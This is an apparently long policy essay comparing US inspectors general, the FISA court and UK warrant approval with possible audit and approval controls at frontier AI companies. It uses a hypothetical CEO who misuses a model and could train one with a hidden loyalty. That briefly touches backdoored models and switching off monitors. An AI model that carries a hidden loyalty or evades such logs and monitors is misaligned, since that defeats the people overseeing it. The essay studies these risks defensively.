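Only the president can remove the CIA's inspector general, and the president must give the intelligence committees detailed written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. This protects the inspector general from the CIA's director, but not from a president who is determined to remove them.

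The CIA inspector's office has its own account in the intelligence budget. Congress sees how much the inspector asked for, how much the Director of National Intelligence proposed instead, and any comments from the inspector on the difference. The inspector also makes the office's final hiring decisions. Inspectors under the 1978 Act may not accept cash bonuses, which an agency head could otherwise use to reward them for reporting few problems.

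Inspectors general have a right to nearly all of their agency's records. Congress strengthened this right in 2016, after the FBI withheld documents from the Justice Department's inspector general. Under the U.S. Code, only a law that expressly mentions inspectors general can now limit their access. They can subpoena contractors and other private parties but not federal agencies, so they depend on the agency to comply. The CIA's director decides whether to fire an employee who refuses to cooperate.

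The power to compel testimony is the weakest of the six parts. Inspectors can question current employees under oath, but most cannot force anyone who has left the government to talk. Officials have avoided questions by resigning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023). Congress gave the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector the power to subpoena testimony in 2022, but had not extended it to inspectors generally. The Justice Department's inspector was unable to interview former attorney general Jeff Sessions for a review of the policy that had separated migrant families at the border, according to E&E News' *IGs seek subpoena clout*.

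Most of the CIA inspector's reports go to the director first. The director must forward a report of a serious problem to the committees within seven days, and may add comments. But the inspector must report directly to the committees if an investigation focuses on the director or certain other senior officials, or if the inspector cannot settle a dispute with the director or obtain important documents. An AI company would need a rule like this for its chief executive.

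### Two investigations that worked

John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began reviewing the agency's interrogation programme in January 2003, after officers told his office about a prisoner's death and the use of unauthorised methods on another prisoner. His report, finished in May 2004, described how CIA personnel had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, and had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the 11 September attacks, 183 times. Helgerson also found that interrogators waterboarded prisoners differently from how the agency had described the technique to the Justice Department's lawyers, who had relied on that description when they approved it.

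The leaders of the intelligence committees received the report in June 2004, two years before most committee members heard about the techniques. Director George Tenet suspended the techniques within weeks, but the agency soon resumed most of them with the Justice Department's approval. The public saw most of the report only in 2009, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

In 2007 the press reported that Michael Hayden, by then the director, had ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. CIA officers had complained that its investigations were slow and biased. Early the next year Helgerson accepted several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his staff. Some of the complaints may have been fair, since an investigation that lasts for years can ruin an innocent officer's career. But Hayden was also defending the interrogation programme before Congress, and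 his inquiry put pressure on Helgerson, who had criticised the programme. Hayden could not dismiss Helgerson, but the 1989 law did not clearly prevent this kind of pressure.

The other investigation concerned national security letters, which allow the FBI to demand telephone, bank and internet records without a judge's approval. Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review how the bureau used them. His staff examined 77 investigative files in four field offices and reported in March 2007 that 17 contained possible violations the FBI had not reported. They also found that the bureau had claimed an emergency in more than 700 letters used to obtain telephone records, sometimes when there was none. In many of the letters, the bureau promised that a subpoena would follow, although no one had requested one.

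Fine did not conclude that agents had broken the law deliberately. The FBI stopped using the emergency letters and created an office to monitor its compliance with the law. The inspector's staff found the violations by choosing files and reading them, rather than through complaints.

### What inspectors achieve and what they leave alone

Inspectors general matter more in national security than in most areas of government because other checks are weak there. *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar, 2012) explains that courts often dismiss national security cases because plaintiffs cannot prove they were affected or because the government invokes state secrets.

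Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within* examines five reviews by inspectors general at the CIA and the departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. The reviews varied greatly in rigour and independence. The best revealed secret practices, identified violations that no court had examined, and criticised conduct even where the law was unclear.

But even the stronger reviews seldom led to compensation for victims, consequences for senior officials or firm new limits on what an agency could do. In 2003, for example, Fine reported that guards at a Brooklyn jail had abused some of the hundreds of immigrants the government detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Former detainees sued, but in 2017 the Supreme Court rejected most of their claims against senior officials.

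Sinnar concludes that inspectors general are good at exposing misconduct and improving an agency's internal procedures. But they may avoid constitutional questions, and they rely on politicians to carry out their recommendations. The Justice Department inspector general's later review of how the FBI obtained permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, also led mainly to changes in procedure. Sinnar favors strengthening inspectors general modestly, but argues that they cannot replace oversight from outside the executive branch.

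This record suggests that an internal investigator might well discover the searches and get the company to tighten its rules on access to conversations, but the directors would decide whether to punish Cole.

### How presidents have removed inspectors

The law has never limited a president's reasons for removing an inspector general. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 serving inspectors general on the day he took office in 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), later practice discouraged new presidents from doing the same, so for decades custom was inspectors' main protection.

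In April 2020 President Trump told Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, who had told Congress about the 2019 complaint concerning Trump and Ukraine. The law required 30 days' notice and written reasons. Trump wrote that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Atkinson and put him on leave immediately, so Atkinson could not use the notice period to finish his work. Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general within two months that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*.

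Congress tightened the rules in 2022. Presidents must now give detailed, case-specific reasons for removing an inspector general, and they can put the inspector on leave during the notice period only if the inspector's presence poses a threat. A temporary replacement must normally come from an inspector general's office. Without this rule, a president could immediately replace an inspector with a political ally from elsewhere in the government.

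On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump removed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. They received identical two-sentence emails that mentioned "changing priorities", according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive. Of the cabinet departments that had inspectors general, all but two lost them. Eight of those removed sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general.

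Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate the inspectors because a court can do so only to prevent irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she did not consider losing 30 days of work irreparable harm.

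Under this ruling, the notice rule does little to protect an inspector from a president who ignores it. The inspectors also asked for back pay, but the judge put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to PYMNTS. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing.

### The law and the intelligence inspectors at the end of 2026

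In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in the Federal Trade Commission case that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The law had previously allowed presidents to remove these officials only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Inspectors general never had that protection, so the ruling did not directly change their position. But the ruling makes it much less certain that Congress could protect them by requiring a good reason for dismissal.

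Inspectors general have a weaker claim to independence than commissioners because they work inside departments the president controls, but a stronger one because they investigate and recommend rather than make rules or run agencies. In November, courts were still working out how far the Slaughter decision reached when a federal appeals panel held a hearing on the removal of members of two obscure government boards (Birle 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

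At the end of 2026, a president could therefore remove the CIA's inspector, or the inspector for the intelligence agencies as a group, for any reason. The law would still require him to give Congress notice and reasons, but if he ignored it, a court might not act in time. The president also chooses replacements, subject to the Senate's approval. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox, a former aide to the then Director of National Intelligence, to Atkinson's old post, where his job included investigating the office he had worked for.

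Inspectors who keep their jobs can still lose access to records. The Homeland Security inspector, one of the two cabinet inspectors Trump had not fired, told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. According to Public Citizen, the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases, and in one case this was holding up a criminal investigation.

Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the common view that Trump has brought the inspectors general under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct", and places much of the blame on Congress. After Trump removed inspectors general in 2025, Congress had the right to demand his reasons but could not make him reinstate anyone. It could have held up nominations or cut funds, but his party controlled both chambers.

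### Internal audit at AI companies

The closest thing a company has to an inspector general is an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board. The practice dates from the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies and banks. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) made the first detailed case for internal audit at AI companies and wrote that, judging by public information, none of the leading developers seemed to have such a team.

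Schuett's argument rests on the fact that directors depend on executives for information. A head of risk reports how dangerous the company's models are, and a head of audit tells the directors how far to trust that report. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework. They could also check the internal safety team promised in the White House accord.

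Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether auditors would have changed the outcome when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. They might at least have given the directors independent evidence.

Internal audit has weaknesses too. It slows work down, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Most seriously for this purpose, senior managers often find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors. Schuett therefore recommends combining internal audit with outside auditors, and expects the law may eventually have to require it.

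*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more practical design. Auditors would test the models, the systems around them (such as logs and access controls), and the way the company makes decisions.

Testing Cole's model would do little to expose him, because it is working exactly as he wants. Auditors would be more likely to catch him by checking who can search customers' conversations and whether the logs record every search. They would also need to check when executives can override the usual controls. Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on documents alone. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had procedures on paper for managing security risks, but failed to fix known flaws and suffered a huge data breach in 2017.

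They favour a head of audit employed by the company who can bring in outside specialists. This person could keep the most sensitive evidence from the outsiders, which would reduce the danger of leaks. But the head of audit could then be the only auditor who had seen the evidence against Cole, which would give Cole a strong reason to get rid of that person.

The board normally approves the audit plan a year at a time, and even high-risk areas usually get only one review a year. If Cole sits on the board, he knows when the auditors will look at the conversation logs. Gomez and colleagues also describe unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks, and automated checks that run continuously. Continuous checks would suit the logs best, as long as Cole's engineers could not switch them off.

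The table compares these designs with the two American laws. Where the designs don't specify a rule, the table gives the usual one in the auditing profession.

| | Most federal inspectors | CIA inspector | Company head of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President and Senate | President and Senate | Board approves the choice |
| Removal | President, with notice and reasons to Congress | President, with notice and reasons to the intelligence committees | Board decides; no duty to tell outsiders |
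| Budget | Can object to Congress | Separate account that Congress can see | Board approves it |
| Records | Nearly all | All that relate to the agency's work | All in principle, though Gomez and colleagues discuss limits on sensitive material |
| Testimony | Under oath, but most cannot compel former staff | Under oath, but no subpoena for testimony | Staff must cooperate, but not under oath |
| Can the boss stop an inquiry? | Generally no | Yes, with reasons to the committees within seven days | Not without the board, in principle |
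| Who receives findings? | Agency head and Congress | Director and committees | Board and senior managers |

The company designs most resemble the laws in how they handle access to records. Gomez and colleagues note that auditors who cannot see technical evidence should promise the board only limited assurance. This rule is useful because a restriction on access would then appear in the auditor's report. The CIA's inspector general must similarly certify twice a year that the office has had full access to information.

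The company auditor has much less power over witnesses than a federal inspector does. Lying to a federal inspector is a crime, while lying to a company's auditor is usually only grounds for dismissal. The threat of dismissal would not worry an engineer who expects Cole to protect him.

The findings also stop at the company's board, which is part of the company and may be friendly with its chief executive, whereas inspectors general report to Congress, which is outside the agencies and has its own voters and budget powers. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, companies must make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as a way to meet this commitment. But if the board ignores a report about Cole, neither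 design requires the auditor to send it to anyone else.

### Who could dismiss Cole's auditor?

Suppose Ms Novak, the head of audit at Cole's company, finds the searches of legislators' conversations and starts asking who ordered them. Neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues say who could dismiss someone in her position. Under the auditing profession's standards, the board decides whether to dismiss her, but the chief executive often handles her pay, staff and other daily arrangements.

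An internal auditor can succeed against senior executives if the board listens. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom, was investigating suspicious accounting entries. When the chief financial officer, to whom she partly reported, asked her to postpone the audit, she went to the chair of the board's audit committee. The board soon dismissed the chief financial officer, and the company admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. Cooper had used her direct access to a director and to the accounting records before anyone could take it away.

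Cole might not need to dismiss Novak. He could put her on leave, as Trump did with Atkinson, or cut off her access to the logs and blame a security problem. He could also order a review of her office, as Hayden did with Helgerson's. A rule that only the board may dismiss her would not prevent any of this, so the board would also have to control her suspension, her access and any inquiry into her work.

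The vote to dismiss an auditor could follow the rule for some smaller federal bodies. When a board or commission runs the body, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing before it can remove the inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The founders control the election of three of Anthropic's seven directors. To dismiss an auditor, those three would need one more vote under a simple majority rule but two more under a two-thirds rule. The director under investigation should not vote. These rules would not help if most of the board preferred not to know what Cole had done.

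Someone outside the board would therefore also need to hear about Novak's dismissal before it took effect. At Anthropic this could be the trustees. At OpenAI it could be the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already have agreements with the company about its safety committee. Her deputy should take over the investigation, so that Cole could not end it by dismissing her.

The inspectors general Trump removed in 2025 had most of these protections on paper. A company could make similar protections harder to ignore by writing them into its charter, because Delaware courts can treat an act that violates the charter as void. But someone with the right to sue would have to do so quickly, and whoever controls enough votes can change the charter.

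A law would be harder for the company to change. For a possible AI project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, because existing inspectors' offices are unlikely to have enough. Congress has created special inspectors before, including one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Private companies could have a rule like the one for large British banks, where a regulator must approve the head of internal audit before they take the job. No regulator has that role for American AI companies, so Cole and his board could choose Novak's successor without outside approval.

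## Approval by a court that hears one side

Inspectors general usually investigate conduct that has already begun. Prior approval requires officials to get permission from someone outside the agency before they act. The United States has required such approval for much of its national security surveillance since 1978, when Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and created a secret court to apply it.

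The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes FISA as a response to surveillance abuses and legal uncertainty. The Church Committee had found that the executive branch wiretapped people for their political views. In 1972 the Supreme Court had required warrants for surveillance of purely domestic threats but declined to decide whether the president needed one to watch foreign powers and their agents.

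### How the government gets an order

When the FBI wants to tap the phone of an American it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, agents and Justice Department lawyers draft an application that identifies the target, describes the communications they want and sets out under oath the facts behind their suspicion. The application also explains how the bureau will limit what it collects, keeps and shares about Americans, under rules called minimisation procedures. The attorney general must approve the application before it goes to the court.

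The facts must establish probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using or about to use that phone. For an ordinary criminal wiretap, police have to show probable cause of a crime. A FISA order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again.

The chief justice chooses the court's 11 judges from the federal trial courts. They serve for up to seven years, and one is on duty each week. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the review process in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government submits a near-final draft of its application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge forms a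 preliminary view, and the staff pass it on to the government, which can then add information, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop it.

The target of a FISA application takes no part in the court's review, because a spy who learned of the application would stop using the phone. Lawyers call this an ex parte proceeding. Judges approve ordinary search warrants this way too, but defendants can usually read the application later and challenge it. Most FISA targets never learn of the surveillance, and courts have almost never let a defendant read a FISA application. The judge on duty may therefore be the only person outside the executive branch who examines the evidence.

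Because nobody speaks for the target, the government's lawyers owe the court a duty of candour and must disclose facts that count against their own request. The court's rules also require the government to report misstatements and breaches of an order as soon as it discovers them, and the court has no investigators of its own to look for them.

### What an approval rate can't measure

Between 1979 and 2012 federal agencies made 33,900 requests to the court, and the judges denied 11. Critics have often cited this 99.97% approval rate as evidence that the court is a rubber stamp. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate committee in 2013 that the rate raised a "serious question" about whether the court was performing its intended function.

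Clarke replies in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that agencies don't send the court a random sample of the surveillance they would like to do. Applications take time, and lawyers who regularly appear before the same judges embarrass themselves by making losing arguments. They also have thousands of past decisions to learn from, and in doubtful cases the judge tells them the likely answer in advance. Judges approve ordinary wiretaps at almost the same rate, granting 99.93% of the 50,419 that state and federal agencies requested between 1968 and 2012.

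The approval rate doesn't show how strict a court is. For example, an agency might want to tap 100 phones but have good evidence for only 60 of them. If the court is strict, the agency learns to apply only for those 60. If the court is lax, the agency applies for all 100. Either way, the court approves every application it receives, so its approval rate is 100%. The strict court would have rejected the 40 weak applications, but it never receives them, so they don't appear in its statistics.

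Walton reported that, by the court's own count, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013. The official statistics for that year, which Lawfare cites, show that the court denied none of the 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance and modified 34, or about 2%. If Walton's rate applied to all 1,588, the court would have prompted changes to about 387 of them, more than ten times the official number. Walton warned that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

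Clarke notes that the government still got more than three-quarters of its requests approved unchanged. A change also doesn't necessarily mean that the judge doubted the government's account. A judge might ask for another paragraph about the target's phone, receive it and sign the order, while still taking the FBI's word for everything in the application.

To measure a judge's deference to the government, an outsider would need to know what was true, what the government told the judge, and whether the judge could have noticed the difference. This information later became public in several cases.

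### What the NSA told the judges

The court can only rule on requests it receives. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush did not ask the court to approve the NSA surveillance programme that Senator Rockefeller later felt unable to evaluate. According to the Federal Bar Association (2016), Judge James Robertson resigned from the court in protest in December 2005, after the press revealed the programme.

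The administration then sought the court's approval. In January 2007 one judge allowed the government to decide which targets had terrorist links. When the order came up for renewal that spring, another judge insisted that the court make this decision for each target. The administration complained that individual applications took too many resources and asked Congress to change the law. Congress gave it most of what it wanted despite the second judge's objection, first in a temporary measure in August 2007 and then in a longer-lasting one, Section 702, in 2008.

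In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had misdescribed the telephone-records programme that Clapper later denied. Judges had been approving the programme since 2006. The records listed phone numbers and call times but not what people said. Analysts were supposed to search them only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. But the NSA was comparing new records every day with a list on which most numbers had never met that test. Shackford reports in *Rubber stumped* that only about 2,000 of some 17,000 had. The agency had repeatedly told the court that every number on the list met it.

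Justice Department lawyers noticed the discrepancy after a briefing at the NSA and reported it to the court. Walton, who was handling the case, wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For several months he required the NSA to get the court's permission for each search, except in emergencies. The judges could hardly have found the fault themselves, because the papers they were given described a system that worked properly. The NSA said that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system, so even honest officials may have been unable to describe it correctly.

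The 2011 case concerned Section 702, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each target. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2023), Congress added it because many foreign targets had started using American internet providers. Once a year, the court reviews the government's written procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected.

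In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA's equipment on major internet cables sometimes captured whole bundles of messages when only one of them concerned a target. Judge John Bates asked for more information, and the NSA examined a sample of about 50,000 intercepted items by hand. Bates estimated from the results that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. In October he ruled that its procedures for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting the scope of a major programme.

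The NSA tightened its procedures, and Bates approved them in November. He had tested the government's claims thoroughly once he had a reason to, but the government itself gave him that reason, after about three years of collection. The public could not read either judge's ruling until 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

Donohue (2021) describes the court's original role as reviewing individual applications for electronic surveillance. A judge who decides whether one suspect is probably a foreign agent is doing a magistrate's normal job. Approving a year of surveillance of people the judge will never hear about is more like approving an agency's regulations, and the judge needs to understand the agency's technology to do it well. *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (Mondale, Stein and Fisher, 2016) argues that this second kind of work changed the court. Walter Mondale had served on the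 Church Committee.

### The Carter Page applications

Individual applications can mislead a judge too. Between October 2016 and June 2017 four judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications.

The FBI had not told the court that Page had for years given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI used one of those contacts as evidence against him in the application. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that contradicted parts of those reports, but the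 bureau kept relying on them without telling the court about the contradictions.

Horowitz's staff found these problems by reading more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 people. The judges saw only the applications and couldn't tell from them that facts had been left out. A judge could have asked whether Page had ever worked with another agency, but the FBI lawyer's altered email suggests that asking might not have been enough. The Justice Department later conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two applications. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance, but he was not satisfied with the explanations he received for the errors.

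The presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, wrote that the FBI's conduct was "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor". The court ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent this from happening again. The court later barred staff from helping to prepare applications while they were under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work.

Horowitz also checked whether the Page case was unusual. FBI rules require agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. His auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices and asked for the files. The FBI could not find four of them. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application.

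The Justice Department then reviewed all 29 applications and told the court that they contained 209 errors, four of which it considered material. It maintained that the surveillance had been justified. This suggests that most of the mistakes were small. But comparing an application with its supporting file checks only what the application includes, and the worst problems in the Page case were omissions. The court had received all 29 applications, and any judge could have asked to see a supporting file, but the court had far too few staff to check the files routinely.

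### FBI searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 forbids the government from targeting Americans, but agencies collect an American's messages whenever they communicate with a foreign target. The FBI can then search the stored messages for the American's name or email address without a warrant.

FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up racial justice protesters, suspects in the 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

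Justice Department reviewers found many of the violations by checking samples of the FBI's searches, and reported them to the court. The judges could not have seen these violations when they gave their approval, because they reviewed the rules once a year and FBI staff made the searches afterwards. In 2018, however, Judge James Boasberg refused to accept the FBI's search procedures, partly because agents didn't have to record why they were searching for an American. The bureau appealed and mostly lost. It then began keeping written reasons, which gave reviewers more to check. Even after learning of the later violations, the court kept renewing the programme, with added conditions.

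*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports that searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, argued that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches.

### Giving the court an opponent

In 2015 Congress created a panel of outside advocates with security clearances. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint one of them unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Boasberg heard from these advocates before his 2018 ruling and accepted several of their arguments.

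These advocates can challenge the government's legal arguments much more effectively than its factual claims. They normally cannot search FBI files, and the court would have had no obvious reason to appoint one for the applications to surveil Page, which looked routine. Only the government can appeal, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress could constitutionally let advocates do so, because an advocate whose argument fails has suffered no personal injury.

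The 2024 law, passed after the FBI's improper searches became public, requires the court to appoint at least one advocate for each annual Section 702 review, unless an appointment would be unsuitable or cause delay. The court must keep transcripts of its hearings, and congressional leaders and senior members of the relevant committees may attend them. For ordinary applications, the law requires sworn statements of fact and restricts the use of press reports and political research as evidence.

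The law also tightened the rules on searches. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must normally approve any search for an American, and the deputy director must approve searches for elected officials, candidates and journalists. But everyone who gives these approvals works for the FBI. The same law widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help with surveillance, which Goitein criticises as a vast expansion.

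The first court to rule that searching Section 702 data for Americans requires a warrant was an ordinary court, where the government faced an opponent. Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident, had pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge before the government told him that it had used Section 702. In a ruling published in early 2025, a federal trial judge held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for his messages. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The case was on appeal a second time when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* appeared.

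Supporters of the existing rules reply that the government may read information it has lawfully collected, just as the FBI can read a suspect's tax return without a warrant. *Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the FISA court has held four times that searching this information is not separate from the original collection under the Fourth Amendment. If so, the court has consistently favoured the government on this question, but this is weak evidence of deference because the judges may simply have the better legal argument.

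### The law in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Collection continued because the court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that the current approval will run out on 17 March 2027. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

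The administration wanted Congress to restore the law. Some members hoped to do so through the annual defence bill, while civil liberties groups wanted a separate debate and a warrant requirement for searches. The question was still unsettled on 18 November.

The rest of the 1978 system remains in force. If Congress does nothing before the current approval expires, the government will generally need an individual order for each target it now covers under Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would again leave the president to authorise surveillance that the court had supervised.

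### Two approvals in the United Kingdom

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue an interception warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. The commissioners are current or former senior judges. In an emergency the minister can issue a warrant without prior approval, but a commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve it. A warrant to intercept the communications of a member of Parliament normally needs the prime minister's approval as well.

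This "double lock" resembles the American system, in which the attorney general must approve a FISA application before a judge sees it. An important difference is that the British commissioners belong to an office that also employs inspectors, who visit the agencies and examine their records. The commissioners who approve warrants can therefore learn from these colleagues how the agencies used earlier warrants.

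Two approvals give little extra protection if both rely on the same false information. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioners' office that it had been keeping intercepted data in computer systems that might not meet the law's requirements for deleting it. MI5 staff had known of serious problems for years, while ministers and judges kept approving warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014 and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. The commissioners' office sent inspectors soon after MI5's report, but it too had relied on MI5 to disclose the problem.

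### Proposals to block the release of AI models

American companies don't need permission to train a frontier model or use one internally. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed that an outside body at least examine the most capable models before they are released to the public.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants the law to restrict this power to the four dangers and to guard against political favouritism, since a president could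 otherwise use the power to punish a company he disliked.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would examine the models and recommend safeguards. It could not approve or block a release, so the decision would stay with the developer. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed its deadline, they could release the model without penalty.

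Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the centre misses its deadline, the company can release the model anyway, whereas an FBI agent normally cannot start a wiretap while the FISA court is still considering the application. OpenAI would presumably reply that a new institution has to build its expertise gradually, and that a slow one with a veto could delay useful products for months. But a company that can release a model without a finished evaluation has less reason to help the evaluators finish on time.

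Khan also observes that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the main risks, and that OpenAI wants the centre to develop them with the companies. The evaluators may have little choice but to work with the companies, which have the models and much of the expertise. But the evaluators would then depend on the companies much as the judges depended on the NSA to explain how its telephone database worked.

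Neither plan would require a chief executive to get permission before using a model inside the company. Anthropic's plan includes a real blocking power, but Amodei describes it as a power over releases, and misuse by a company's leaders is not among the four dangers. A law could define deployment to include internal use, which would make sense for automated research because most of it happens inside the company. Even then, the evaluators would assess whether the model was dangerous, so Cole could still use a model that had passed every test to search legislators' conversations.

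OpenAI's plan would give outsiders a better view of internal use by requiring periodic independent assessments of highly capable internal deployments and the company's own monitoring. If assessors found, for instance, that executives' accounts were not monitored, they would report this to CAISI, but neither they nor CAISI could order the company to monitor them.

### What Cole would have to ask for

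A company with thousands of AI agents could not seek approval for everything they do. It could have an outside reviewer approve general rules for routine work once a year, as the FISA court does under Section 702, and require individual approval for a few dangerous actions. The FBI's improper searches suggest that searches for particular people should also require individual approval.

Cole would then need individual permission to search customers' conversations by name, employer or political opinion. The same rule could cover using a helpful-only model outside the testing team and any request to switch off logs or monitors. It should also cover training meant to change how a model treats particular people, companies or political questions, because someone could use it to plant a secret loyalty.

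Permission from a manager would be worthless, because every manager answers to Cole. The company could copy the British arrangement and require two approvals, one from a senior employee responsible for privacy or security and one from a reviewer whom Cole cannot appoint or dismiss. The trustees could choose the reviewer at Anthropic, and the foundation's safety committee could do so at OpenAI. A government official would be more independent of the company but a poor choice for this task, because the official could learn a good deal about legislators from requests to search their conversations.

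The reviewer would also need to know whether the request was accurate. Cole's staff could ask for 5,000 conversations from congressional accounts and say they wanted to check whether the assistant treated political offices fairly. Because that project is plausible, a reviewer who saw only this description might well approve it, as four judges approved the surveillance of Page.

A reviewer at an AI company has one advantage over those judges. Much of the evidence against the Page applications lay in files the court never saw. Cole's model, however, needs written instructions, and the reviewer can demand the exact text along with the list of accounts. An instruction to summarise what each office thinks of the AI bill would contradict the stated purpose. An advocate for the customers could also ask why the project needed the names of the offices. Afterwards, Novak, the head of audit, could compare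 the approved text with what the model received.

Training would be harder to review. A company might describe a training run as making a model more helpful to business customers, while a few thousand examples among millions taught it to favour Cole. The reviewer would need the data and specialists to search it, and they might still miss the examples. The company could at least file a digital fingerprint of the approved data, so that an auditor could later check that nobody had swapped it.

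The applicant would also need a personal reason to be candid. A government lawyer can lose the right to practise for misleading a judge, but an engineer faces no comparable penalty for misleading a company reviewer. Requiring a named employee to sign each request would help, because that employee could no longer claim to have misunderstood what the search was for. Cole would also find it harder to get someone to sign.

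The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as when a customer appears to be planning an attack. FISA lets the attorney general authorise emergency surveillance before the court approves it, as long as the government applies to the court within seven days. A company could likewise let staff search before getting approval, provided that the reviewer was told at once and could order them to delete the results.

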